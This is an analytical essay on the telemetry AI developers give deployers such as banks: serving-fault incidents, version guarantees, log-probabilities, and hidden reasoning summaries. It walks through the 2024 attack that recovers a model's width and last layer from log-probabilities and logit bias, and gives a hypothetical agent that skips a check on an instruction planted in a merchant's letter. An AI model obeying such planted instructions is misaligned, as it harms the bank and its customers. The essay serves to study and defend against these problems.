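- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had sat idle for over an hour. The model became forgetful and repetitive until the fix on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader test later showed a 3% drop in performance for two models, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

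None of these affected the API. A bank that had built its own agent on the API would have noticed nothing, but its programmers could have had problems for a month if they used Claude Code. A deployer that buys a finished product instead of building its own system lets the developer set the reasoning effort and write the instructions, and a change to either can do as much damage as a change of model.

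LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses Anthropic of silently degrading the product for seven weeks and argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not a detailed explanation weeks later. The charge is partly unfair, because Anthropic had explained the 4 March change in a message inside the product, and for several days in April none of the three problems was active. But Anthropic shipped the deletion bug without knowing about it. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

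A fault at the Chinese developer Zhipu AI appeared only when its servers were busy. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, an unsigned summary of the company's own report, users of its GLM-5 models complained of garbled text, repetition and odd characters in long coding tasks. Engineers could not reproduce these errors in a standard set-up, only under simulated heavy traffic. They then found that one request could overwrite memory that another was still using.

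Zhipu also found a warning sign in speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. The model accepted very few guesses when the text was garbled and unusually many when it was repetitive. Zhipu now stops an answer when the number accepted goes outside set limits. The servers already produce these numbers when they run the model, and the numbers contain none of the customer's text, so a developer could easily attach a simple warning to a response. However, these details come from a summary by an unknown writer, which is poor evidence, and its figures for how often the fault occurred contradict one another.

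OpenAI's notices from 2026 are much shorter than any of these reports. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reproduces a May notice in which the company said it was investigating reports of GPT-5.5 "performing worse for some users". OpenAI announced a mitigation that night and full recovery a day later, but gave no cause. Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, a less reliable source, reports that the head of Codex publicly blamed two bugs from the previous 48 hours. If so, a deployer had to follow an employee's posts to learn more than the official record contained. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records that in August some customers of GPT-5.6 Terra received incomplete, malformed or unexpected content for about 11 hours.

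### What a version name fixes

In September 2025, the day before the postmortem appeared, Anthropic's documentation told customers that models with the same date in their names "are identical across all platforms and do not change". This may have been true of the weights, but Sonnet 4 customers on Anthropic's own API were by then far more likely to have had a request misrouted than those on Vertex AI.

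The current wording is narrower. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that "the underlying model remains constant" for as long as an ID exists. IDs have not contained a date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but each is still a fixed snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. A deployer that trusts the developer can therefore rule out new weights when a model's behaviour changes, and has to look for other causes.

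Limited numerical precision can change a model's answers. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.3002 and 0.3001. In the 16-bit format that Anthropic uses for these probabilities, the representable numbers near 0.3 are about 0.002 apart, so both values round to the same number and the software cannot tell which was larger. Using a different chip, or doing the same sum in a different order, can change which token is chosen. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer can change too. Most such differences are harmless, but a bank would care about the few that turn an approval into a refusal.

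Routing adds variation even when it works correctly. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, its customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI have been able to choose between two kinds of endpoint (the network address at which a company serves a model) since Sonnet 4.5. A global endpoint sends each request wherever there is capacity, while a regional one keeps the data in a particular area. A regional endpoint should narrow the range of machines, but it doesn't guarantee a particular chip. Developers also redirect some requests for safety reasons.

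Aliases are even riskier, because the weights can change too. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code alias "opus" currently refers to Opus 5.5 on Google's cloud and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's. Two offices of one bank that use different clouds could therefore run the same command and get models from different generations.

OpenAI has gone somewhat further by offering a configuration fingerprint, a short code returned with a response that represents the set-up behind it. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Chat Completions* says that repeatable results are not guaranteed and tells customers who want them to watch this code for changes in the backend. This is the closest thing in the documentation to the server label that a bank would want, but OpenAI's description does not list what the code covers. If the code does not reflect the type of chip, it would miss the kind of problem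 that Codex had with older hardware, and if it covers every minor setting, it may change so often that customers stop checking it.

Retirement notices give deployers time to test a replacement before a version stops working, but they don't cover changes during the version's life. Status pages cover faults only after someone has noticed them. OpenAI's page reports combined availability across all customers and models, with a warning that an individual customer's experience may differ. One entry, OpenAI's *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), reports a mitigation and then a recovery without describing the issues. Less than two hours into a longer incident in July 2026, BTW Media noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the cause, the region, the failure rate or the number of customers affected, though OpenAI may not yet have known.

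### Testing from outside

Outsiders can't inspect the servers, so researchers have tried to detect changes from the answers alone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin describe the best-known method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They send the same prompts to the service they want to check and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

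Their measure of difference, the maximum mean discrepancy, needs only a score for how alike two answers are, and a simple one works well: count the positions at which both answers have the same character. Then combine three averages:

difference = (average likeness within pile A) + (average likeness within pile B) − 2 × (average likeness between A and B)

If both piles come from the same model, answers are about as alike across the piles as within them, and the result is close to zero. If the service has altered the model, answers are less alike across the piles, and the result is larger. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (its median power was 77.4% against a range of alterations). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to test commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints,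 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

A bank that uses Claude has no trusted copy of the model to compare it with. It can save answers from the week it approved the model and compare later answers with those, which would reveal a change but not whether the change was for the worse. For example, Anthropic's repair of its token-selection fault slightly altered which tokens could be selected, so a sensitive test might have raised an alarm about the repair. Partial faults are a worse problem because they affect so few answers. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a bank that sends 250 test prompts should expect two bad answers, which is too few to stand out.

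Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how to detect when a service secretly substitutes a cheaper model. They found that tests based on text alone work poorly when the substitute is a compressed copy of the real model, or when the service uses the substitute for only some requests. Where a service provides log-probabilities, tests that use them work better.

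Deployers can also get more from the errors they already record. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hospitals, which may not know when a vendor has updated a model's weights, monitor models by ability instead of by task. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally find information missing from each, but too rarely to see a pattern in any one task. When the hospital pools the reports, it sees that the omissions happen when the input is very long. It could find this cause only because it knew the length of each input. If the cause were a fault in a group of servers, pooling would show that something was wrong but not what.

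### How much a server label would help

A rough calculation shows how much guessing a label would save. Suppose a bank's agent normally gets 10% of requests wrong. A fault then sends 16% of requests to bad servers, where the error rate doubles to 20%. The bank's overall error rate becomes

0.84 × 10% + 0.16 × 20% = 11.6%

The bank wants a test with 5% significance, so that a two-sided comparison raises a false alarm only one time in 20 when nothing has changed. It also wants 80% power, so that it catches a real change of this size four times in five. The normal distribution gives a multiplier of 1.96 for the first requirement and 0.84 for the second. For two groups of equal size with error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard formula for the number of requests in each group is

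n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Without labels, the bank can only compare all its traffic before the fault with all its traffic afterwards:

n = 7.84 × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.116 × 0.884] ÷ 0.016² ≈ 5,900

So it needs about 5,900 graded requests from each period, or 11,800 altogether. (A graded request is one for which someone has checked whether the answer was right.)

With a server label on each response, the bank can compare the bad servers with the good ones in the same period. The difference is now ten percentage points instead of 1.6. The groups are unequal, because only 16% of a total of N requests come from the bad servers, so the formula becomes

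N = 7.84 × [(0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.16 + (0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.84] ÷ 0.10² ≈ 870

Grading about 870 requests, about 140 of them from the bad servers, is enough and takes less than a thirteenth of the work.

The calculation assumes that the bank knows which label to compare. If it had to check 20 labels, it would need a stricter threshold for each to limit false alarms. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 raises the total to about 1,650, which is still far below 11,800. Sticky routing raises the total in both cases, because ten bad answers from one conversation carry less information than ten from separate conversations.

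Labels help much more when a fault affects few requests. If only 0.8% of requests go to the bad servers, as in Anthropic's case for most of August, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 10.08%. Detecting that rise without labels would take about 2.2 million graded requests in each period, more than any bank will ever have. With the right label it would take about 16,000. That is still too many for almost anyone to grade by hand, but software could grade them if the errors were easy to recognise, such as a payment instruction in the wrong format.

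Manual grading would still be slow. Staff who review 50 cases a day would need 118 days to grade 5,900 requests and about 17 days to grade 870, whereas the worst phase of Anthropic's routing fault lasted about a week. A deployer with automated checks would have benefited from labels while the fault was still running, but a bank that relies on manual review would have benefited mostly afterwards, when deciding which answers to correct.

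### Why developers keep quiet

Anthropic said in its postmortem that it does not typically share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold such detail, since serving a model cheaply is a large part of the business and the methods are trade secrets. When Zhipu changed how its chips divide up a model's working memory, it could process between 10% and 132% more on long requests, depending on their length. Rivals would want to know the method, but Zhipu published it anyway, so not every developer judges the risk the same way.

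Configurations also change constantly. While looking for the cause of the Codex complaints, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn a piece of software on or off) and was removing 80 more. It also reviewed over 100 code changes to one layer of its service. Notices about every such change would be too numerous for customers to use. A bank that tested the model at 5% significance after each of 140 harmless changes should expect about seven false alarms.

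Most changes are probably harmless. OpenAI found that its software had begun adding two extra line breaks around one part of the prompt and concluded that they made no difference. In IsDown's copy of the August notice, Anthropic says that it often makes changes for efficiency and always intends to keep quality the same. Anthropic also says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Customers have no way to check this, so a developer that keeps its serving methods secret has to ask for their trust.

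These are good reasons not to publish a description of every change, but they are much weaker reasons not to attach a label that has no meaning outside the company. If a response carried the code "K7", a rival would not learn which chip or software produced it. A customer with a lot of traffic could still count the codes, time the responses and estimate how many groups of servers there are. Customers might also resend requests until they reached a group they liked. A developer could limit both problems by changing the codes every month and keeping its own record of what they meant.

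A label would also help before the developer knows about a fault, which the faster notices that LeadDev wants could not do. Anthropic could not have warned anyone about its routing fault in the first half of August because it did not yet know about it, but a label would have been on the responses from the first day.

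## Token probabilities and what they reveal

A bank could use a server label to see which machines had produced an answer, and token probabilities to see how close the model came to giving a different one. The model calculates these probabilities for every token it writes, whether or not anyone asks for them, so sending them would take less extra computation than most other telemetry. In 2024 researchers also used them to work out part of the design of several commercial models.

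Suppose a bank asks a model to sort customers' messages using a single word. For one message, the model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.70, "dispute" 0.20 and "other" 0.10. An API reports the natural logarithms of these numbers, which are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and each drop of 2.30 means a token is ten times less likely. Logarithms are convenient for longer answers because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their log-probabilities add up to −0.38, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.68.

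### Deciding which answers to check

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out to be right 80% of the time. A bank can measure this by grading a sample and sorting it by the model's confidence. Suppose it grades 1,000 messages:

| Average confidence | Messages | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 90% | 5 points |
| 0.75 | 300 | 66% | 9 points |
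| 0.50 | 100 | 40% | 10 points |

Weighting each gap by its share of the messages gives the expected calibration error:

0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.7 points

This model is overconfident, but its confidence still helps staff find its mistakes. Of its 222 mistakes, 162 are in the two lower groups, which contain 400 messages. If staff review those 400 messages, they see 73% of the mistakes, whereas 400 messages picked at random would contain about 40%. The bank would have to repeat the grading after each model update, because a new version could be more or less overconfident than the old one.

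Some deployers use token probabilities to gauge a model's confidence in its output. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using log-probabilities as a "lightweight 'confidence' signal" for classification labels.

The method works best when the answer is one word from a short list. In a longer answer, low probabilities may reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the facts. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to dispute a payment, and the model could answer "60 days" (probability 0.35), "sixty days" (0.35), "two months" (0.20) or "90 days" (0.10). No answer has a probability above 0.35, which looks like serious doubt, but the first three mean roughly the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.90.

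Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured uncertainty over meanings instead of words. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates the entropy of the groups, which is a standard measure of how spread out probabilities are:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

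The entropy for the four wordings above is 1.29. Grouping the first three gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. If every answer had the same meaning, the entropy would be zero. A bank could set a limit and send any answer whose entropy exceeds it to a person.

According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review for doctors, semantic entropy consistently beat token-level confidence at detecting errors, both in question answering and in longer texts. It also raised overall accuracy when the system answered only questions it was fairly certain about. However, Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers the model gives arbitrarily. If the model has learned a wrong deadline and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero and the bank gets no warning.

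### Sampling instead of receiving the numbers

Semantic entropy also has a variant that needs no log-probabilities. The bank asks the same question ten times, and if nine answers mean 60 days and one means 90, it uses 0.9 and 0.1 as the probabilities. Ten answers give only a rough estimate. If the true split is 90 to 10, there is a 35% chance that all ten agree and the bank sees no uncertainty.

*SelfCheck-Eval* describes an even simpler substitute, which counts how often each word appears across all the repeated answers. A word's estimated probability is its count plus one, divided by the total number of words plus the number of different words. If the answers contain 200 words in total and 50 different words, with "60" appearing nine times and "90" once, the estimates are 10 ÷ 250 = 0.04 for "60" and 2 ÷ 250 = 0.008 for "90", so an answer containing "90" would stand out. The method can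 also combine the counts of words with very similar meanings. These estimates ignore word order and are not the model's own probabilities, but anyone who can send a prompt can calculate them.

The cost of sampling depends on the task. For the dispute question, the bank pays for ten extra answers and for software to group them. Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 comparisons, or 90 if the software checks each pair in both directions. Log-probabilities would not save most of this cost, because the bank would still need several answers to group. They would only let it weight the groups more accurately.

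The difference is much larger for one-word labels. The bank needs to send a message only once if it uses log-probabilities, but it would have to send the same message about 320 times to estimate a probability of 0.70 by sampling, to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

### Outputs too rare to see in a test

Sampling takes the most requests when the bank wants to measure the probability of a rare output. Suppose its model labels transfers "allow" or "block", and gives "allow" a probability of 0.0001 for a transfer that matches a known fraud. The bank would need to repeat the request about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. With log-probabilities, it could read the risk from a single response, where "allow" would have a value of −9.21. If criminals attempt 10,000 such transfers a day, the bank should expect to let one through each day.

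However, this covers only one exact prompt, and the prompts that trigger bad outputs may themselves be rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that large-scale use can make a very unlikely event eventually certain. For example, an output with a one-in-a-million chance per request has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million requests.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compared several methods on small test models, using eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. Always giving the same estimate produced an average loss of 6.5 on one model and 6.9 on another (lower is better), while the best method on each had a loss of 2.2 and 3.2 respectively. Both used importance sampling,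 which samples inputs likely to trigger the output more often and then corrects the estimate for this bias.

The 2026 work found a serious weakness in this approach. The search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate falls to zero. A bank that took that zero literally would conclude that the model was safe when the search had failed. The developer is better placed than the bank to use these methods, since some rely on the model's internal activations and others search through huge numbers of inputs. It could run them on the kinds of message the bank expects and pass on only the estimate.

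### Noticing a small change

Log-probabilities also show changes too small to alter most answers. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "fraud" for a test message from 0.70 to 0.69. To detect this from the answers alone, the bank would need about 33,000 answers from before the update and as many from after it, by the formula used earlier for comparing error rates. The log-probability falls from −0.357 to −0.371, which a few requests could reveal if the service returns nearly the same value each time.

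The same request can return slightly different token probabilities each time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by averaging each token's log-probability over repeated requests, each for a single token of output. The paper's test could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and cost a thousandth as much as existing methods. It would also react to harmless changes, as would a sensitive test on the text.

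### How outputs gave away a model's width

Just before it chooses a token, a model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer is a fixed matrix that turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

scores = W × h

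Here h is the hidden state and W is the matrix. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width of h. Meta's LLaMA 7B, an open-weight model, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the 4,096 numbers in h determine 32,000 scores.

A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five shows why this matters. Suppose the matrix sets the score of "approve" to the first hidden number and the score of "decline" to the second. "Refer" gets their sum, "refund" gets twice the first minus the second, and "wait" gets the second minus the first. Three prompts produce the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 5), and therefore these scores:

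| Prompt | approve | decline | refer | refund | wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the table can work out that row C is three times row B minus row A. Every further prompt would also give a combination of rows A and B. The table's rank is the largest number of its rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, the same as the width, so the outsider has learned the width without seeing the matrix or any hidden state. Log-probabilities work almost as well as scores, because each is a score minus a number that is the same for the whole row.

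Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this first on open-weight models, where they could check the result. In five of six cases they got the width right or missed it by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but which they measured as 757. They found that the model uses only 757 independent directions at normal precision.

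They then tried five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
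| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The recovered layers were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from an ambiguity that outputs alone cannot resolve. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state and halving every entry in the matrix would leave the scores unchanged. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how an attacker can reduce this ambiguity to rotations and reflections if the model, like many, rescales its hidden state so that it always lies on a sphere.

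*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness. The researchers put the cost of exploiting it in gpt-3.5-turbo at under $1,000 and estimated the model's width at about 4,096. The width is partly a guess, because their measurements gave 4,600 to 4,650 and they rounded down. They did so because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty outputs would have made the model look wider. They also suggested that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known models of that width are about that size.

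The direct harm seems small. In LLaMA 7B, the last layer holds about 2% of the parameters. Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers. Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width would not help a competitor improve its own model. But OpenAI had refused to publish GPT-4's size or architecture, and it asked Carlini's team not to publish the widths of its GPT-3.5 models, so it evidently thought such facts worth protecting.

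### What the developers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them, either to block the attack or to make it more expensive. The attack relied on combining log-probabilities with logit bias, a setting that lets a customer raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Access to both made the attack ten times cheaper, so an obvious remedy was to forbid customers to use them in the same request.

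Both groups point out that withholding log-probabilities would not have been enough, because an attacker can still recover the scores with logit bias alone, though at greater cost. Removing logit bias would have worked, according to Finlayson and colleagues, who in 2024 knew of no way to recover the full outputs without it. But some customers use the setting to force answers into a particular form or block certain words, and they would have lost that ability. Carlini and colleagues suggest a list of forbidden tokens as a partial replacement.

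A bank can route uncertain answers to staff or check for changes by reading the scores, without altering them. The 2024 attack is therefore a good reason to restrict logit bias but a rather weak one to remove deployers' access to log-probabilities. Developers have another reason to remove it, because a rival that trains its own model on their outputs can learn more when those outputs include probabilities.

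Carlini and colleagues also describe a defence that would barely affect customers. The developer can add extra columns to the last matrix and feed them random noise, so that the model appears wider than it is. They made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024. The noise has to be weak enough not to affect the answers noticeably but strong enough to look real.

### The same leak as a check on the developer

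Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as useful to customers. In the toy model, every possible row lies on one plane within a five-dimensional space, and the matrix determines the plane. A different model has a different matrix and therefore a different plane, so the plane can serve as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with many copies saved during training. An output from one copy fitted that copy's signature but not those of the copies saved just before and after it.

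A deployer could use this to narrow down the cause of a change. If the scores for a fixed prompt change but the plane does not, the developer may have changed the model's hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the plane changes completely, the developer has probably retrained the whole model.

The check could also reveal a host that sells an open model under another name, although the host could avoid detection by retraining the model slightly. One auditor could work out the signature and share it with every customer. But the method needs scores for thousands of tokens, not just a few, so the changes that made the attack harder also made this check harder.

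### Which models still return log-probabilities

OpenAI and Google have both cut back since then. In its guide to the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the company tells customers to remove every request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Two of the models cannot run without reasoning. In late November 2026 the position was as follows:

| Model | Log-probabilities |
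|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |

OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a limit of five likely tokens at each position. The limit later rose, and a user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* reports successfully requesting 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. But OpenAI is retiring its older models, and its *Create chat completion* gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

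Even permitted requests have not always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested several models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error whenever the user asked for more than one. GPT-5.4 later accepted requests for 20, but a smaller version still failed. The developer who wanted confidence scores for labels got an empty list whenever the request also required the answer to follow a fixed format. A bank would want that format for its labels.

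Google introduced log-probabilities on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". This was an exaggeration, since log-probabilities describe the model's choice of words and not the reasons behind it. In December 2025, Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* still listed an option to return between 1 and 20 candidates per token, but by July 2026 Google Cloud had removed the entry. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, J_Kvt asked whether the missing support was a fault or a decision. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is "WAI" (working as intended). The older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them for J_Kvt.

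Some customers seem to have had no warning. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests that had worked until that day began to fail. These were preview models, which customers should expect to change. Even so, a bank that used token probabilities to choose which answers staff reviewed would have immediately lost that safeguard.

Neither company's documentation links the restrictions to the 2024 attack. For reasoning models, a simpler explanation may be that log-probabilities are less informative. Suppose a model reasons its way to "decline" in seven runs out of ten and to "approve" in the other three. By the time it writes the answer, its hidden reasoning already contains the conclusion, so it may give either word a probability of 0.99. A bank that received only this number would think the model was almost certain, but it would probably see the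 disagreement if it asked ten times. Repeated sampling can therefore reveal uncertainty that the answer's log-probabilities miss, but it costs more because the bank pays for the reasoning each time.

### Giving out part of the numbers

The usual compromise between sending every token's probability and sending none is to send only those of the few most likely tokens. Five are plenty for a bank that sorts messages into three categories, and one is enough for some tests of whether the model has changed. A short list is less useful for rare outputs, because an unlikely token may not be on it. However, a missing token cannot be more likely than the last one listed, so if the last token in a list of twenty has a probability of 0.00002, any missing token has at most that probability.

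Returning fewer log-probabilities does little for security if the API still lets users set logit bias. Carlini and colleagues could recover the model's token scores even when an API returned a single log-probability, though less precisely.

Rounding is another option, and its effect on the bank depends on which number the developer rounds. If it rounds probabilities to two decimal places, 0.0001 becomes zero and the bank can no longer see the probability in the fraud example. If it rounds log-probabilities to one decimal place, −9.21 becomes −9.2, and the bank still knows the probability to within about 5%. Rounding would also blur the exact relationships between rows that the attack depends on. Carlini and colleagues found that enough random noise would stop the attack but could make the model less useful, and coarse rounding involves a similar trade-off. It would also hide the smallest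 changes from a bank testing for them, though this might matter little if the changes were harmless.

OpenAI may already alter the token probabilities it sends. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that the company hides information about special tokens and masks the probability of any chosen token outside the top 20. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If true, a bank measuring calibration would get misleading values for the model's least likely choices. A developer that masks or rounds its figures should therefore disclose how it does so.

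Google has also tried a daily quota on requests that return log-probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reached the limit after three calls. That is too few for almost any use. A somewhat larger quota would be enough for a daily test of whether the model has changed, but not for a bank that wants to check the model's confidence in every answer.

For that bank, limiting access to vetted customers makes more sense. An attacker can evade per-account limits by opening many accounts, and Carlini and colleagues note that catching this would require the developer to pool all its customers' queries, which raises privacy problems. A developer that has verified a bank's identity has much less need to pool queries, and it can forbid attempts to reconstruct the model in the contract. The bank can also withhold the probabilities from its own customers, who need only the answer.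 Small deployers might not qualify, or might find the vetting too expensive. A developer could give them a daily quota instead, so they could at least check whether the model had changed.

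## Hidden reasoning and the fear of copying

A bank would want the reasoning trace to see how a model arrived at its answer, because token probabilities do not show this. OpenAI has withheld the trace from customers of its hosted models since 12 September 2024, when it introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains the decision to hide o1's reasoning from users. OpenAI wanted to read the reasoning, for example to look for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if the model could write freely, so it did not train the reasoning to follow its policies or suit users' preferences. As a result, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, without saying how much each reason mattered. It acknowledged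 that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in its answers and by showing users a summary.

The monitoring argument is much stronger against showing the raw text to the public than against showing it to a bank's security staff. If millions of people could read the text, embarrassing passages would circulate and OpenAI would face pressure to train them away, which would make the text less useful for monitoring. A bank would create little of that pressure if it fed the text to its own monitoring software and showed none of it to customers. The competitive argument still applies to the bank, because a rival could learn from any leaked copy.

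OpenAI charged for the hidden text all the same. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this "a frustrating detail".

### What customers get now

The standard interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not return the raw reasoning text from current hosted models. Each company offers a summary and also sends an encrypted copy of the reasoning that the customer can store but not read. The table draws on OpenAI's reasoning guide, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's *Gemini thinking*, as they stood on the dates shown.

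| Developer | Date | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 November 2026 | On request; the newest models may require the customer to verify its organisation | By default when OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic | 25 November 2026 | On request for newer models; by default for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | With every block of reasoning |
| Google | 24 June 2026 | On request | With every reasoning step |

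All three charge for the full reasoning, including what the customer never sees. OpenAI and Google also report how many tokens the reasoning took, which is a small piece of telemetry. If routine disputes take about 400 tokens of reasoning and one takes 9,000, that case was probably difficult, and a person could look at it first.

The encrypted copy lets a model resume its work after an interruption, such as a lookup of a card payment. The bank sends the copy back unchanged with the result of the lookup, and the developer's server, which alone has the key, decrypts it for the model. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening his own logs to read the model's reasoning and finding only a 600-character signature.

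Developers have also restricted how customers can reuse these strings. OpenAI's API discards the reasoning if a customer moves a conversation to another organisation, a different family of models or a less capable model, which OpenAI describes as one of its "safeguards against distillation". Starting with GPT-6.2, the API also discards reasoning if the customer edits an earlier part of the conversation or changes the safety identifier attached to the request. An honest bank could easily do either, for example by masking a card number in an earlier tool result or attaching the identifier to only one of two requests. The agent would then continue without its earlier reasoning and might do worse. OpenAI returns a code that gives the reason for the removal, so the bank can find out what caused it.

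Some customers used to receive a model's full reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned it, while the newer Claude 4 models returned summaries. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosts of its open-weight models can pass on the raw reasoning, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". A bank can therefore get the raw reasoning if it accepts a less capable model.

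### What a summary can leave out

At Anthropic, a separate model summarises the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but the summariser has to select them without being told what the bank is looking for. According to OpenAI's guide, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, so a short summary of a long trace leaves out nearly all of it.

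Suppose the raw reasoning includes the sentence "The merchant's letter says to approve refunds under $150 without checking, so I'll skip the check." A summary might read "Reviewed the merchant's evidence and approved the refund." This is accurate, but it omits what the bank needed to know, which is that the model skipped a check because of an instruction in the merchant's letter.

The bank could measure how often this happens by planting a harmless instruction in 100 test documents and checking whether the summary mentions it each time the agent obeys. If the agent obeys 40 times and the summary mentions the instruction in only 25 of those cases, summaries miss about three in eight. The bank would not know whether, in the other 15, the summariser dropped the instruction or the model never wrote about it.

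A summary can also contain ideas that had no visible effect on the answer. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a customer asks for the capital of France. In the summary, the model considers mentioning Paris's history and art to add some charm, but it answers only "The capital of France is Paris." Someone auditing a loan decision should be careful not to assume that everything in a summary influenced the result.

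Sometimes the API returns no reasoning summary. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply describes missing summaries from o3 as "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request includes tools. Agents nearly always use tools, so summaries would be missing where deployers most want a record. In another thread, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, someone reproduced a fault that left summaries empty on three GPT-5 models when the customer chose the concise setting.

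### What a bank would do with the reasoning

A model's reasoning is useful for diagnosing mistakes. Suppose the bank's agent rejects a customer's claim, saying she reported the payment too late. She had given the date as 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and staff can see from the reasoning that the model read it as 4 March. From the answer alone, they might have suspected the policy document or a change of model. The bank can prevent the mistake by having its software spell out the month. Google advises customers to analyse its reasoning summaries to understand failures and improve their prompts.

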